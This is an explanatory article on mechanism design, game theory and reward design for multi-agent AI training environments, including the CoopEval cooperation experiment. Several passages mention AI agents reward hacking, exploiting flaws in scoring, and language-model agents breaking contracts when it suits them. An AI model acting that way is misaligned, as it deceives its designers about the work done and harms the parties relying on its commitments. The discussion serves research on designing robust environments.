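# Mechanism design and algorithmic game theory in the building of training environments for AI agents

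## Games, mechanisms and training environments: the basic ideas

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules under which self-interested participants produce a desired outcome. Algorithmic game theory uses the tools of computer science to study strategic behaviour, including how much computation such rules require and how bad outcomes can be without them. Both fields are now relevant to training AI agents. An agent learns in a training environment, a simulated world with its own rules, tasks and scoring. If other agents act there too, what it learns also depends on them. The designer is the person or team who chooses the rules, rewards and participants, and their problem looks much like one economists have worked on since the 1960s.

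### One agent, then several

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action from what it has observed. Training changes the policy so that actions that brought high reward become more likely. Nobody shows the agent a correct move, so the designer can convey what they want only through the reward.

The standard model for a single agent is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that sets the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each transition, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ below 1, which shrinks a reward for every step the agent must wait for it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the example of a corridor of three cells. A step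 succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Entering the right-hand cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, and γ is 0.9. The value of standing in the middle cell is V(M) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V(M), or about 0.976. The left cell is one step further from the reward, so V(L) = 0.8 × 0.9 × V(M) + 0.2 × 0.9 × V(L), or about 0.857. Stepping right is best in both cells, and an agent that explores for long enough will learn this.

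The calculation holds only if the chance of a successful step stays at 0.8. If a second agent in the corridor can block the way, that chance depends on the second agent's policy. If the second agent is also learning, the chance changes during training, and a policy that was best early on may be poor later.

In *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), Littman argued that the Markov decision process was the wrong foundation for multi-agent learning because it does not account for other agents that adapt. He borrowed the Markov game from game theory, in which each agent has its own actions and reward function, and the next state and every agent's reward depend on the actions of all the agents. A Markov game with only one agent is a Markov decision process. When there are several agents, each is part of the others' environment, so a policy that does well against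 some co-players (the other agents in the same environment) may do badly against others.

Littman's experiment, a toy football game on a four-by-five grid, shows the difficulty on a small scale. He trained some players by Q-learning, a one-agent method that estimates the long-run value of each action. A Q-learner that had practised against a randomly moving opponent won 99.4% of its games against such an opponent, but only 26.1% against a simple hand-written player. A Q-learner that had practised against another Q-learner won 76.3% against the same hand-written player, which Littman attributed to luck. He then froze each policy and trained a new challenger to beat it. The Q-learners never scored against their challengers. Their policies were deterministic, meaning that they always made the same move in the same position, and in this game every deterministic attack can be blocked perfectly.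 Players trained by Littman's own method, which randomises to do as well as possible against the worst-case opponent, still won 35.0% and 37.5% of their games against challengers.

Garrido-Merchán notes that treating the other agents as part of a fixed world is exact while their policies are frozen but fails once they learn. A score from self-play, where an agent trains against copies of itself, likewise measures how a pair of policies performed together, not how good either one is.

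### The Prisoner's Dilemma

A Markov game with no states, in which each player moves once, is a table of payoffs. A payoff is what a player gets from an outcome; in training, it is the reward the agent learns from. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
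|---|---|---|
| Row player cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row player defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The row player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the column player does (3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, 1 instead of 0 against a defector). An action dominates another if it gives a higher payoff against everything the other players might do. Defection dominates cooperation for both players, so both defect and each gets 1, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated. A game in which each player gains by not cooperating, although all do better if all cooperate, is a social dilemma. If we measure welfare, meaning how well the whole group does, by the sum of payoffs, it is 4 when both cooperate, 3 when only one defects and 2 when both defect.

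Many games have no dominant action, and the usual prediction for them is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switched to cooperating would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not, since either player could move from 2 to 3 by defecting. An equilibrium therefore need not be good for anyone. Sometimes an equilibrium requires the players to randomise. In rock, paper, scissors, any fixed choice loses to an opponent who expects it, so the only safe policy is to play each option at random a third of the time. Other games have several equilibria, such as everyone driving on the left or everyone driving on the right. In large games, computing even one equilibrium can be very hard.

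Repeated play and binding contracts can make cooperation worthwhile. A more direct method is to subtract 1.5 from the payoff of anyone who defects. Cooperation then becomes the dominant action, because a player gets 2 for cooperating and 1.5 for defecting when the other player cooperates, and 0 for cooperating and −0.5 for defecting when the other player defects.

### When the rules are the unknown

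That fine is a small example of mechanism design. Game theory usually predicts behaviour from given rules, whereas mechanism design looks for rules that will produce a desired behaviour. The Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007), a public account of the work of that year's economics laureates Leonid Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson, traces the field to a definition Hurwicz gave in 1960. He defined a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every combination of messages. Designing one is hard because the participants have private information that the designer needs, and they may profit by misreporting it.

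Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, begins with a seller who wants a single item to go to whoever values it most but doesn't know how much anyone values it. If the seller gives it away free to whoever names the highest value, everybody exaggerates. If the winner pays the winning bid, bidders bid less than the item is worth to them, by an amount that depends on guesses about their rivals. The economist William Vickrey's solution was the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

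In an example from Garrido-Merchán, an item is worth 10 to a bidder and the best rival bid is 7. An honest bid of 10 wins at a price of 7, for a gain of 3. A bid of 12 wins at the same price and gains the same 3, while a bid of 5 loses the item and gains nothing. If the item is worth only 5 to the bidder, an honest bid loses and costs nothing, but a bid of 8 wins at a price of 7, for a loss of 2. Garrido-Merchán explains that the bid determines whether the bidder wins, but not what the bidder pays. A dishonest bid therefore cannot lower the price, and it can change the outcome only by winning an item that costs too much or losing one that was worth buying.

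A mechanism is incentive compatible if honest or intended behaviour is also each player's best choice. The second-price auction is incentive compatible in a strong sense, because honesty is best whatever the other bidders do. In a weaker sense, honesty need only be best when everyone else is honest. The revelation principle, which requires only the weaker sense, is that any outcome a mechanism produces in equilibrium can also be produced by a direct mechanism, where participants report their private information and honest reporting is an equilibrium.

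The proof is by construction. In an ordinary auction where the winner pays the winning bid, two bidders whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 each bid half their value in equilibrium. We can build a new auction in which the bidders report their values and the auctioneer enters half of each report as a bid in the old auction. Misreporting in the new auction has the same effect as bidding something other than half one's true value in the old one, which lowers the bidder's expected payoff. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium of the new auction, and it produces the same outcomes as the equilibrium of the old one.

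Because of the revelation principle, a designer doesn't have to search every possible set of rules, and can prove that some goals are out of reach. In an example from the Nobel Prize account, Erika owns a piano that Peter might buy, and neither knows what it is worth to the other. Ideally they would trade whenever Peter values it more, but Erika gains by overstating her value and Peter by understating his. Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that no incentive-compatible direct mechanism with voluntary participation produces every worthwhile sale, and by the revelation principle no other mechanism does either. If both values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best possible rules produce a sale only when Peter's value exceeds Erika's by at least 1/4.

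Honest reporting is harder to ensure without money. If a rule uses participants' rankings to choose among three or more outcomes, any of which it might select, the only way to never reward a false ranking is to let one participant dictate the outcome. This is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, and Nisan gives a proof of it. A mechanism with a good honest equilibrium may also have much worse equilibria. Maskin found the first general solution to this problem in 1977.

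An externality is an effect of an action on someone whose payoff the actor does not count. The winner of a second-price auction imposes one on the runner-up, who would otherwise have won the item, and pays a price equal to the runner-up's loss. When money is available, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism extends this reasoning to any set of outcomes. It selects the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each participant the amount by which its presence reduces the total reported value for the others.

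Garrido-Merchán gives an example with two items, A and B, and three bidders, here called Ann, Ben and Cleo. Ann values A at 6, Ben values B at 5, and Cleo values the pair at 9 but either item alone at nothing. Ann gets A and Ben gets B, for a total value of 11. Without Ann, Cleo would get the pair, and the total value to Ben and Cleo would be 9 instead of 5. Ann pays the difference, 4. Ben's payment, calculated the same way, is 9 − 6 = 3. Again, each bidder does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others do.

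### Computation, worst cases and the price of anarchy

Those payments depend on finding the best allocation, which may be hard to compute. Thirty items form more than a billion possible bundles, and a bidder may value each bundle differently. In *Algorithmic mechanism design*, the 1999 paper that gave the field its name, Nisan and Ronen considered computing problems whose participants follow their own interest instead of the algorithm. They proposed choosing payments that make the intended behaviour worthwhile. The field requires rules that a computer can carry out in reasonable time. A designer cannot always use an approximation to meet this requirement, because honest reporting may stop being the best choice when a fast, roughly optimal allocation is used in the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment formula.

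Computer scientists also tend to want worst-case guarantees, while economists more often assume a known distribution of values and work with averages. One such guarantee is the price of anarchy, the ratio of the best welfare a central planner could arrange to the welfare in the worst equilibrium among selfish players. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, welfare is 4 when both players cooperate and 2 when both defect, so the price of anarchy is 2.

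The usual illustration, which the economist Arthur Pigou described in 1920, has two roads from a suburb to a station. The wide road always takes 1 hour. The narrow road takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it. Since the narrow road never takes more than an hour, every selfish driver chooses it, x rises to 1, and everybody's trip takes an hour. A planner would instead minimise the average time, which is x × x for the narrow road plus (1 − x) × 1 for the wide one. The average is lowest at x = 1/2, when half the drivers take an hour, the other half take thirty minutes, and the average is 3/4 of an hour. The price of anarchy is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3.

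Among road networks of any size in which travel times grow linearly with traffic, none has a higher price of anarchy than this small network's 4/3 (Sakos, 2025, *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy*). That result assumes that each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. If there are few players and each adds noticeably to congestion, the maximum rises to 5/2.

A toll on the narrow road equivalent to half an hour of driving time produces the planner's split. Drivers now compare x + 1/2 on the narrow road with 1 on the wide road, so traffic settles at x = 1/2. The toll equals the delay that one more driver causes everyone else at that split, so it puts a price on the externality. Average driving time falls to 3/4 of an hour. Drivers are no better off until someone returns the toll money to them, because those on the narrow road spend half an hour driving and pay the equivalent of another half,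 and those on the wide road still spend an hour.

Giving players more options can also make them all worse off. In a network that Dietrich Braess described in 1968, drivers split evenly over two routes and each trip takes 90 minutes. If a free, instantaneous link is added between the routes, all the drivers switch to a path that uses it, and every trip then takes two hours. A designer who gives learning agents an extra action may likewise find that they do worse.

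Garrido-Merchán recommends working out the price of anarchy before blaming the learning algorithm when trained agents get a poor result. The rules produce a shortfall of that size against a central planner even when every agent plays well. Better optimisation will not close the gap, though a toll might. For a class of games that includes this kind of routing, Tim Roughgarden showed that the price-of-anarchy bound applies not only at equilibrium but also to the average result of agents who are still learning, provided that each does about as well in the long run as it would have done with any single fixed action.

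### Reward design beside mechanism design

The designer of a training environment writes rules and rewards, then observes the behaviour they produce. This resembles mechanism design closely enough that many terms in one field can be matched with terms in the other. The table follows Garrido-Merchán's, with some entries shortened.

| Mechanism design | Design of a training environment |
|---|---|
| Mechanism | Reward function together with the environment's rules |
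| Desired social choice | Specification of the behaviour the designer wants |
| Report of private information | What an agent declares about its own ability or preferences |
| Incentive compatibility | Reward hacking does not pay |
| Voluntary participation | Taking part beats opting out |
| Payment or transfer | An extra term in the reward |
| Externality | Effect of one agent on the rewards of others |
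| Price of anarchy | Loss from training agents separately instead of planning centrally |
| Toll | A change of reward that moves the equilibrium |

Reward hacking, in the fourth row, means getting a high score without doing what the designer wanted. Garrido-Merchán treats it as a failure of incentive compatibility, and treats designing a reward for one agent as a mechanism design problem with a single participant.

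The correspondence between mechanism design and training environments is useful but imperfect. An auctioneer has to take the bidders' values as given, whereas the designer of a training environment chooses the agent's payoffs. The private information is therefore whatever the scoring cannot detect about what the agent did, such as whether a program that passes its tests is actually correct. The agent's possible actions also differ. A proof of incentive compatibility covers only the messages that the mechanism accepts, such as bids in an auction, but an agent with access to a command line can do many things that nobody listed and the proof does not cover.

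### What an environment contains today

For an agent built on a large language model, a training environment is mostly software wrapped around the model. It supplies tasks, tools, participants and scoring. One current framework is verifiers, Prime Intellect's open-source library for creating environments in which to train and evaluate language models (Brown 2026, *verifiers 0.4.1*, released 3 November).

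In July 2026, Prime Intellect's *verifiers v1* introduced a design that divides an environment into three separable parts. A taskset contains the data, tools and scoring for the work. A harness is the program in which the model runs, such as the coding agent Codex. A runtime is where that program executes, often an isolated container. Any taskset can run under any compatible harness, so a designer can change the harness while keeping the task and scoring fixed.

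The announcement includes a toy taskset of a hundred sums, such as "What is 7 + 7?" Its scoring function returns 1 if the model's last reply exactly matches the stored answer and 0 otherwise, so a model that answered "It is 14" would score 0. The designer meant to reward correct addition, but the function rewards a particular string of characters. The difference hardly matters for sums, but in a software task, Prime Intellect's *Multi-Agent Systems in PRIME-RL* observes, tests may require a particular implementation detail and give a valid solution zero.

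That post, from August 2026, extended the framework to several agents. The designer now writes a short program that sets who acts and in what order, which participants learn, and what reward each receives. In one ready-made environment, a judge agent inspects a solver's work and can overrule the automatic tests. In another, a simulated user talks with an assistant. By default, the user's policy stays frozen and only the assistant learns, so the assistant again faces a single-agent problem. In a third, two models play Kuhn poker, a miniature form of poker. The opponent improves as the policy does, and the training system compares each role's rewards with that role's own past rewards, since rewards may differ by position.

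The most instructive case for mechanism design is an environment in which a proposer writes problems and a group of solvers, four by default, attempts them. Solvers earn a reward for correct answers. The proposer earns 4r(1 − r), where r is the share of solvers who succeed. With four solvers, it earns 1 if two succeed, 0.75 if one or three succeed, and 0 if none or all do. Prime Intellect chose the formula so that the proposer would aim for problems of medium difficulty, from which the solvers have most to learn. This arrangement is a mechanism in Hurwicz's sense, and it can be analysed as an auction is, by asking whether the intended behaviour earns the most. The formula would also give a high reward for a problem that solvers can only guess at, if they guess correctly about half the time. A designer who wanted problems that teach something would have to add another check.

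### Four views, and what divides them

Researchers differ over which part of such an environment to work on. Some think designers should change the rules, using contracts, penalties or other institutions, so that cooperating is in each agent's interest. Others think good rules are too hard to derive by hand, and that a planner should learn them in a simulated economy where the agents learn at the same time. A third view is that the choice of co-players matters more than the rules, because an agent learns the behavior its co-players reward. The last proposal is to reduce or remove the conflict of interest, by giving all agents a common reward or letting them trade shares in one another's rewards.

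The disagreements are largely about evidence. Mechanism design predicts what players do at an equilibrium, but trained agents may settle into different behavior or never settle at all. It is often unclear whether an environment tests cooperation and strategy or something easier that resembles them. Training can teach agents to exploit flaws in the scoring, and competition may reward deception or harm to people outside the game. An agent may also behave well in an artificial world for reasons that do not hold elsewhere.

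## The view that designers should change the rules so that cooperation pays

Two selfish players in the Prisoner's Dilemma both defect. A designer who wants them to cooperate can train or prompt them to care about each other, or change the rules so that even selfish players would choose to cooperate. Supporters of changing the rules argue that kind dispositions may not last under pressure to win.

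Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes a platform where AI agents from different companies buy services, share resources and negotiate on behalf of users with different goals. The platform's operator can set its rules but has little control over the agents' objectives. Prompting a model to adopt a prosocial persona, or fine-tuning it on moral decisions, may make it more cooperative, but its developer or user has to choose to do this, and those who decline can take advantage of those who agree.

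Selection makes the problem worse, because an agent that gives up payoff for others earns less than one that doesn't, so kindness tends to disappear if people copy or retrain whichever agents earn most. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which agents that learned independently in one-round dilemmas tended to end up defecting, and more recent work in which language models with stronger reasoning cooperated less. If more capable agents are better at finding the selfish choice, designers should set the rules so that cooperating is in each agent's own interest.

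The argument is weaker inside a closed training environment, because the designer controls the rewards as well as the rules and could reward kindness directly. It applies fully once the agent leaves that environment and interacts with strangers.

### Four mechanisms on one matrix

Tewolde and colleagues study four "cooperation mechanisms" that can be added to a game. All four leave players' original actions available and bring in no payoff from outside the game. The examples below use the Prisoner's Dilemma matrix from the previous section, where mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0.

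Repeating the game with the same players can make cooperation pay. Suppose each player cooperates until somebody defects and then defects forever, a strategy known as grim trigger, and that each round is followed by another with probability δ. A player who defects gains 1 immediately (3 instead of 2) but loses 1 in every later round (1 instead of 2). The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), which exceeds 1 when δ is above 1/2, so a defector then expects to lose more than it gains. With δ = 0.8, a player expects 10 in total from cooperating throughout and only 7 from defecting at once.

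The players must not know which round is the last. If they did, they would defect in that round, since no punishment could follow. They would then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Strategies milder than grim trigger can also work. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's previous move, did especially well in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments.

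Reputation extends this reasoning to players who keep changing partners. A defector still gains 1 now and loses 1 in each later round if its future partners learn what it did and punish it. But it is hard to decide what counts as bad behaviour. Under image scoring, the simplest norm, cooperating is good and defecting is bad. Suppose Dana cheats Eli, and Farid, who meets Dana next, defects to punish her. Image scoring gives Farid a bad reputation too, so players may stop punishing defectors to protect their own reputations. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) notes that such simple norms are not enough to maintain cooperation.

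*How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) describes several norms that also take the partner's reputation into account. Under one of them, simple standing, defecting is bad only if the partner has a good reputation, so Farid keeps his good reputation. To apply this norm, an observer must know Dana's reputation when Farid met her, which depends on whom she had played before and on their reputations in turn.

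Mediation gives the players a third option, which is to let a trusted mediator move for them. Everyone knows the mediator's plan in advance. In this example, the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
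| Row delegates | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Delegating gives the row player the same payoff as defecting if the other player cooperates or defects, and 1 more if the other player delegates. A selfish player therefore loses nothing by delegating instead of defecting.

Contracts let the players agree on payments that depend on what they do. Suppose a contract makes a lone defector pay its victim an amount t. The defector's payoff falls to 3 − t and the victim's rises to t. If both defect, the payments cancel. Against a cooperator, cooperating is better when 2 exceeds 3 − t, and against a defector it is better when t exceeds 1. Both conditions hold whenever t is above 1, so any such payment makes cooperation dominant. With t = 1.5, a lone defector and its victim each get 1.5. The fine in the previous section had the same effect on behaviour, but neither player received the money.

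Talking is not enough. Tewolde and colleagues point out that if players only exchange non-binding messages beforehand, defection remains dominant.

### Why all four can work, and why they may fail

*CoopEval* contains a theorem that covers all four mechanisms. It applies to any game with a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player strictly prefers. Under mediation or contracts, the players can obtain the better outcome's payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The same holds for repetition and for reputation with full histories, if another round is likely enough. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its plan at any point in the game, even at points the players would never reach if everyone kept to the plan. This rules out empty threats, because a player must be willing to carry out any threat it makes.

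The proof uses the idea behind grim trigger. Everyone plays their part in the better outcome, and if anyone deviates, everyone returns to the original equilibrium. Because that is an equilibrium, nobody gains by deviating from the punishment. Under repetition, a player who deviates from the better outcome gains at most a fixed amount once and then loses something in every later round, so deviating is unprofitable when δ is high enough. The reputation proof uses the standing norm in the same way.

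With mediation, the plan is for all players to propose the same mediator, vote only for it, and delegate to it if it wins. The mediator plays for the better outcome if everyone delegates and plays the old equilibrium otherwise, so a player gains nothing by refusing to delegate. With contracts, each player who does its part collects a payment from every other player that is large enough to outweigh any gain from deviating. The payments cancel if everyone does their part.

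The theorem establishes that a cooperative equilibrium exists, but the players may not reach it. In all the dilemmas that Tewolde and colleagues study, unconditional defection by everyone also remains a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Cooperating with a partner who will always defect lowers a player's payoff, delegating gains nothing if the other player won't delegate, and a contract has no effect if the other player won't sign it. A designer who adds one of these mechanisms makes cooperation possible for selfish agents, but must still find a way to get them to cooperate.

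A stricter procedure can eliminate the bad equilibrium. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, studied Markov games in which one agent makes a take-it-or-leave-it contract offer that any other agent can veto. They proved that if the agents can see the whole state and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximizes total welfare.

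However, the proposer takes all the gains. On the matrix above, the second player would get 1 without a contract. The proposer can offer a contract that secures mutual cooperation and charges the second player 1 for signing, so the second player still gets 1 and the proposer gets 3. Limiting the size of transfers would make the result fairer but might reduce welfare. Letting several agents make proposals doesn't solve the problem either, because bad equilibria can then return, as Christoffersen and colleagues show.

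### The CoopEval experiment

Tewolde and colleagues tested whether language models find the cooperative equilibria. They used six models from 2025 or earlier: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points, and labelled the actions neutrally so that it would be less likely to recognise a famous game.

The models played four dilemmas. The first was the Prisoner's Dilemma with the matrix above. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each player gets that amount. Otherwise both get the lower number, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other, so each wants to undercut the other until both name 2. In the Public Goods game, three players each decide whether to contribute one unit to a pool, which grows by half and is shared equally,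 so a contributor gets back only half of its unit. In the Trust game, one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

In a design called cross-play, every model played every other model and copies of itself in each position, and the researchers ran each combination three times. In the reputation games, players instead got new partners each round. Under repetition and reputation, δ was 0.8 and the players saw the last three rounds. These settings are enough to support cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because three rounds of punishment reduce a defector's expected payoff by 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95, while defecting gains 1. Under mediation and contracts, each model proposed a design, all the models voted, and they played under the winning design. In total, the models made more than 50,000 decisions.

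In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates, averaged over the four dilemmas.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.321 | not available |
| Reputation, with the records of earlier partners | 0.227 | not available |
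| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o cooperated often, about half the time in three of the games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the average payoff rose from 1.10 without a mechanism to 1.77 with repetition, 1.83 with mediation and 1.84 with contracts, out of a possible 2.

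The order of the top three depends on the game. Much of the lead for contracts comes from Public Goods, where they scored about 0.88 on the same scale, compared with 0.47 for mediation and 0.33 for repetition. Repetition was best in the Trust game. Contracts could also leave a player worse off than if everyone had defected. In Public Goods, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points under contracts, though with a very wide margin of error, compared with the 1 point it would have got from universal defection. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

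The last column comes from replicator dynamics, a model of selection borrowed from evolutionary biology. Strategies that earn more than average become more common, and payoffs are then recalculated for the new population. Here, each step multiplies a model's share by e raised to 0.1 times its payoff, and then rescales the shares to add up to 1. If two equally common models earn 2 and 1, their shares after one step are about 52.5% and 47.5%. The researchers ran 1,000 steps, starting from an equal mix of the six models.

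Without a mechanism, selection removed GPT-4o and with it most of the remaining cooperation. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection favoured the models that cooperated well with one another, and welfare rose almost to the maximum. This difference is the best evidence in *CoopEval* for changing the rules, because it directly addresses the fear that pressure to win destroys cooperation.

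The result is still evidence about selection among six finished models, none of which learned anything during the experiment. A model trained under these rules might exploit them in ways that none of the six tried. The equal starting mix also matters, because universal defection is still an equilibrium and a population that began close to it might stay there.

### Why reputation did worst

The theorem gives little reason to expect reputation to do so much worse than the others. The theorem's guarantee is somewhat weaker when players see only a partner's own record or only the last few rounds, because the cooperative outcome is then a Nash equilibrium that may depend on empty threats. But the three-round limit also applied to repetition, which did far better.

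Tewolde suggests that the difference lies in how easily an agent can see what a mechanism changes and decide what to do. A contract states the new payoffs, and with a mediator the agent only has to decide whether to delegate. With reputation, an agent has to read a history, work out what it implies about the partner, and guess how later partners will interpret its own choice. In the reputation games, 58% of the models' explanations mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions, far more than under any other mechanism.

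Several results fit this explanation. Adding the records of earlier partners, which the stronger theoretical guarantee requires, lowered the score from 0.321 to 0.227. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with partners' own records, the average payoff fell from 1.54 at δ = 0.7 to 1.32 at δ = 0.9, although a higher chance of another round should help cooperation. The models usually punished a partner who had just defected, but they cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no history, so a good record brought no benefit.

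The models also had no agreed norm for judging histories, so each judged them for itself, and one defector could spoil the records of many others. Tewolde says that a version that let the agents agree on a norm might do better, and that the ranking applies to these particular implementations. Most of the shortfall came from Public Goods and the Traveler's Dilemma. With partners' own records, reputation scored about 0.67 in the Trust game but 0.17 in Public Goods and 0.04 in the Traveler's Dilemma, where most of the models often defected in the first round, before there was any history to misread.

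Reputation did best in a fifth game, the Stag Hunt, which Tewolde and colleagues used as a check. Mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium in that game, so players only need confidence that the others will cooperate. The average payoff was 4.96 out of 5 with partners' own records, 4.33 with contracts and 3.67 with no mechanism. Records may reassure players even when they are too hard to use to deter cheating.

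*Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) shows that in every stable way of sustaining cooperation by reputation in group games, players help if everyone in the group has a good reputation and stop if even one member has a bad one. It also reports that current language models judge reputations too leniently to prevent exploitation reliably. The players in *CoopEval* erred in the other direction, so models seem to struggle more with using reputations consistently than with a fixed bias towards leniency. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studies gossip as a way for self-interested agents to share reputations without the central monitor that many classic models assume.

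### Which changes of reward move an equilibrium

Some changes to what agents earn leave a game's equilibria unchanged. The fine and the contract payment both made cooperation dominant because they depend on what a player does and the player cannot refuse to pay. A contract works because the players commit to the payment before they act. If players may instead choose to give away some of their reward after the game, a selfish player keeps it, so nobody expects a gift or cooperates to earn one. Christoffersen and colleagues cite a proof that such gifts cannot change a game's Nash equilibria.

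Reward shaping adds small rewards for intermediate steps to speed up learning. These rewards can change which policy is best, even when the designer meant only to make the best policy easier to find. In the three-cell corridor from the previous section, suppose the designer adds a bonus of 1 for every step from the left cell to the middle. An agent could step back and forth between the two cells, collecting the bonus repeatedly without ever reaching the goal.

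Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. With potentials of 0 for the left cell and 1 for the middle, and γ = 0.9, a step right earns a bonus of 0.9 and a step back costs 1. Because the step back comes one move later, its discounted cost is 0.9, so the round trip earns exactly nothing. Over a whole run, every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. What remains is −Φ of the starting state, which no policy can affect. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, any other form of addition can make a worse policy look best in some environments.

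Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the result to several agents. If the other agents' policies are fixed, shaping changes the return from each of an agent's policies by the same amount, so its best response stays the same. The Nash equilibria therefore don't change, however many agents receive shaping. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proved that shaping must be potential-based to preserve the equilibria in every such game.

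Shaping can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko used a game in which the first agent chooses between a safe reward of 9 and a gamble. If it gambles, the two agents get 10 for choosing the same action and −10 for choosing different ones. Ordinary Q-learners coordinated on the 10 in 72% of runs. Potentials that encouraged coordination raised this to 100%. Potentials that encouraged mismatching reduced it to 0%, but the agents took the safe reward instead, because a mismatch was not an equilibrium and shaping could not make it one. A plain bonus of 30 for mismatching did change the equilibrium by raising the mismatch's payoff to 20, and the agents learned to mismatch.

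Potential-based shaping therefore cannot solve the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual defection is the only equilibrium. It may help where a mechanism has already created a good equilibrium alongside the bad one. *MARS-RA* (2026) applies the technique to teams of cooperating agents, with potentials that change during training as estimates of each agent's contribution improve.

Christoffersen and colleagues tested binding transfers of reward on learning agents. In Cleanup, one of their games, agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only if somebody cleans a river. Cleaning earns nothing, so selfish agents leave it to others. A contract let an agent offer a transfer of reward for each piece of waste removed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, groups of two, four and eight agents reached the best possible welfare with contracts, while agents that trained separately or could only give gifts settled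 into poor equilibria.

Standard training with contracts did less well in Cleanup with four or eight agents. The agents had to choose contracts before they had learned how to behave under them, so they estimated each contract's value unreliably. The researchers then split training into two phases. In the first, the agents practised under random contracts. In the second, they kept that behaviour fixed and learned which contracts to propose and accept. In the three more complex games, this method matched or beat a single controller of all the agents in every case except a two-agent game with so much room that the agents hardly interfered with each other.

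### Enforcement, transfers and authorship

Critics ask who would enforce such contracts. In the experiments by Christoffersen and colleagues, a signed contract changes the reward itself, so no agent can break it. The designer of a training environment can always arrange this, because the environment calculates the rewards. Outside such an environment, agents may be able to sign a contract and then break it. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that language-model agents broke contracts when it suited them. Prohibiting violations in the prompt, or giving the agents incentives through repeated dealings, made violations less common but often lowered utility substantially. The paper concludes that real institutional incentives will be necessary.

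This supports changing the rules rather than relying on good character, but it also raises a problem for training. An agent trained only under automatic enforcement has never been able to break a promise, so it has not learned to keep one. The *CoopEval* models cooperated under contracts and defected without them, as one would expect of agents that cooperate only because the rules reward it.

An outside enforcer must also know what the parties agreed to. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) treats the contract as a shared record that every agent can inspect and sign. Its benchmark, CT-Bench, compares records ranging from formal notation to ordinary language. Ordinary language can cover more contingencies, but the agents in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* failed to include them.

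Some payoffs cannot be transferred. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of an item that has sentimental value to its owner and would be worth less to anyone else. Repetition, reputation and mediation avoid this difficulty because they need no payments. But the theorem covers only outcomes that everyone prefers to the equilibrium, and the outcome with the highest welfare may not be one of them. In a driving game used by Christoffersen and colleagues, cars ahead of an ambulance lose a little by letting it through, and the ambulance gains a great deal. The cars have no selfish reason to give way unless the ambulance can compensate them. A designer can always move training rewards between agents, because the rewards are only numbers, but the agents may later work in places where no such payment is possible.

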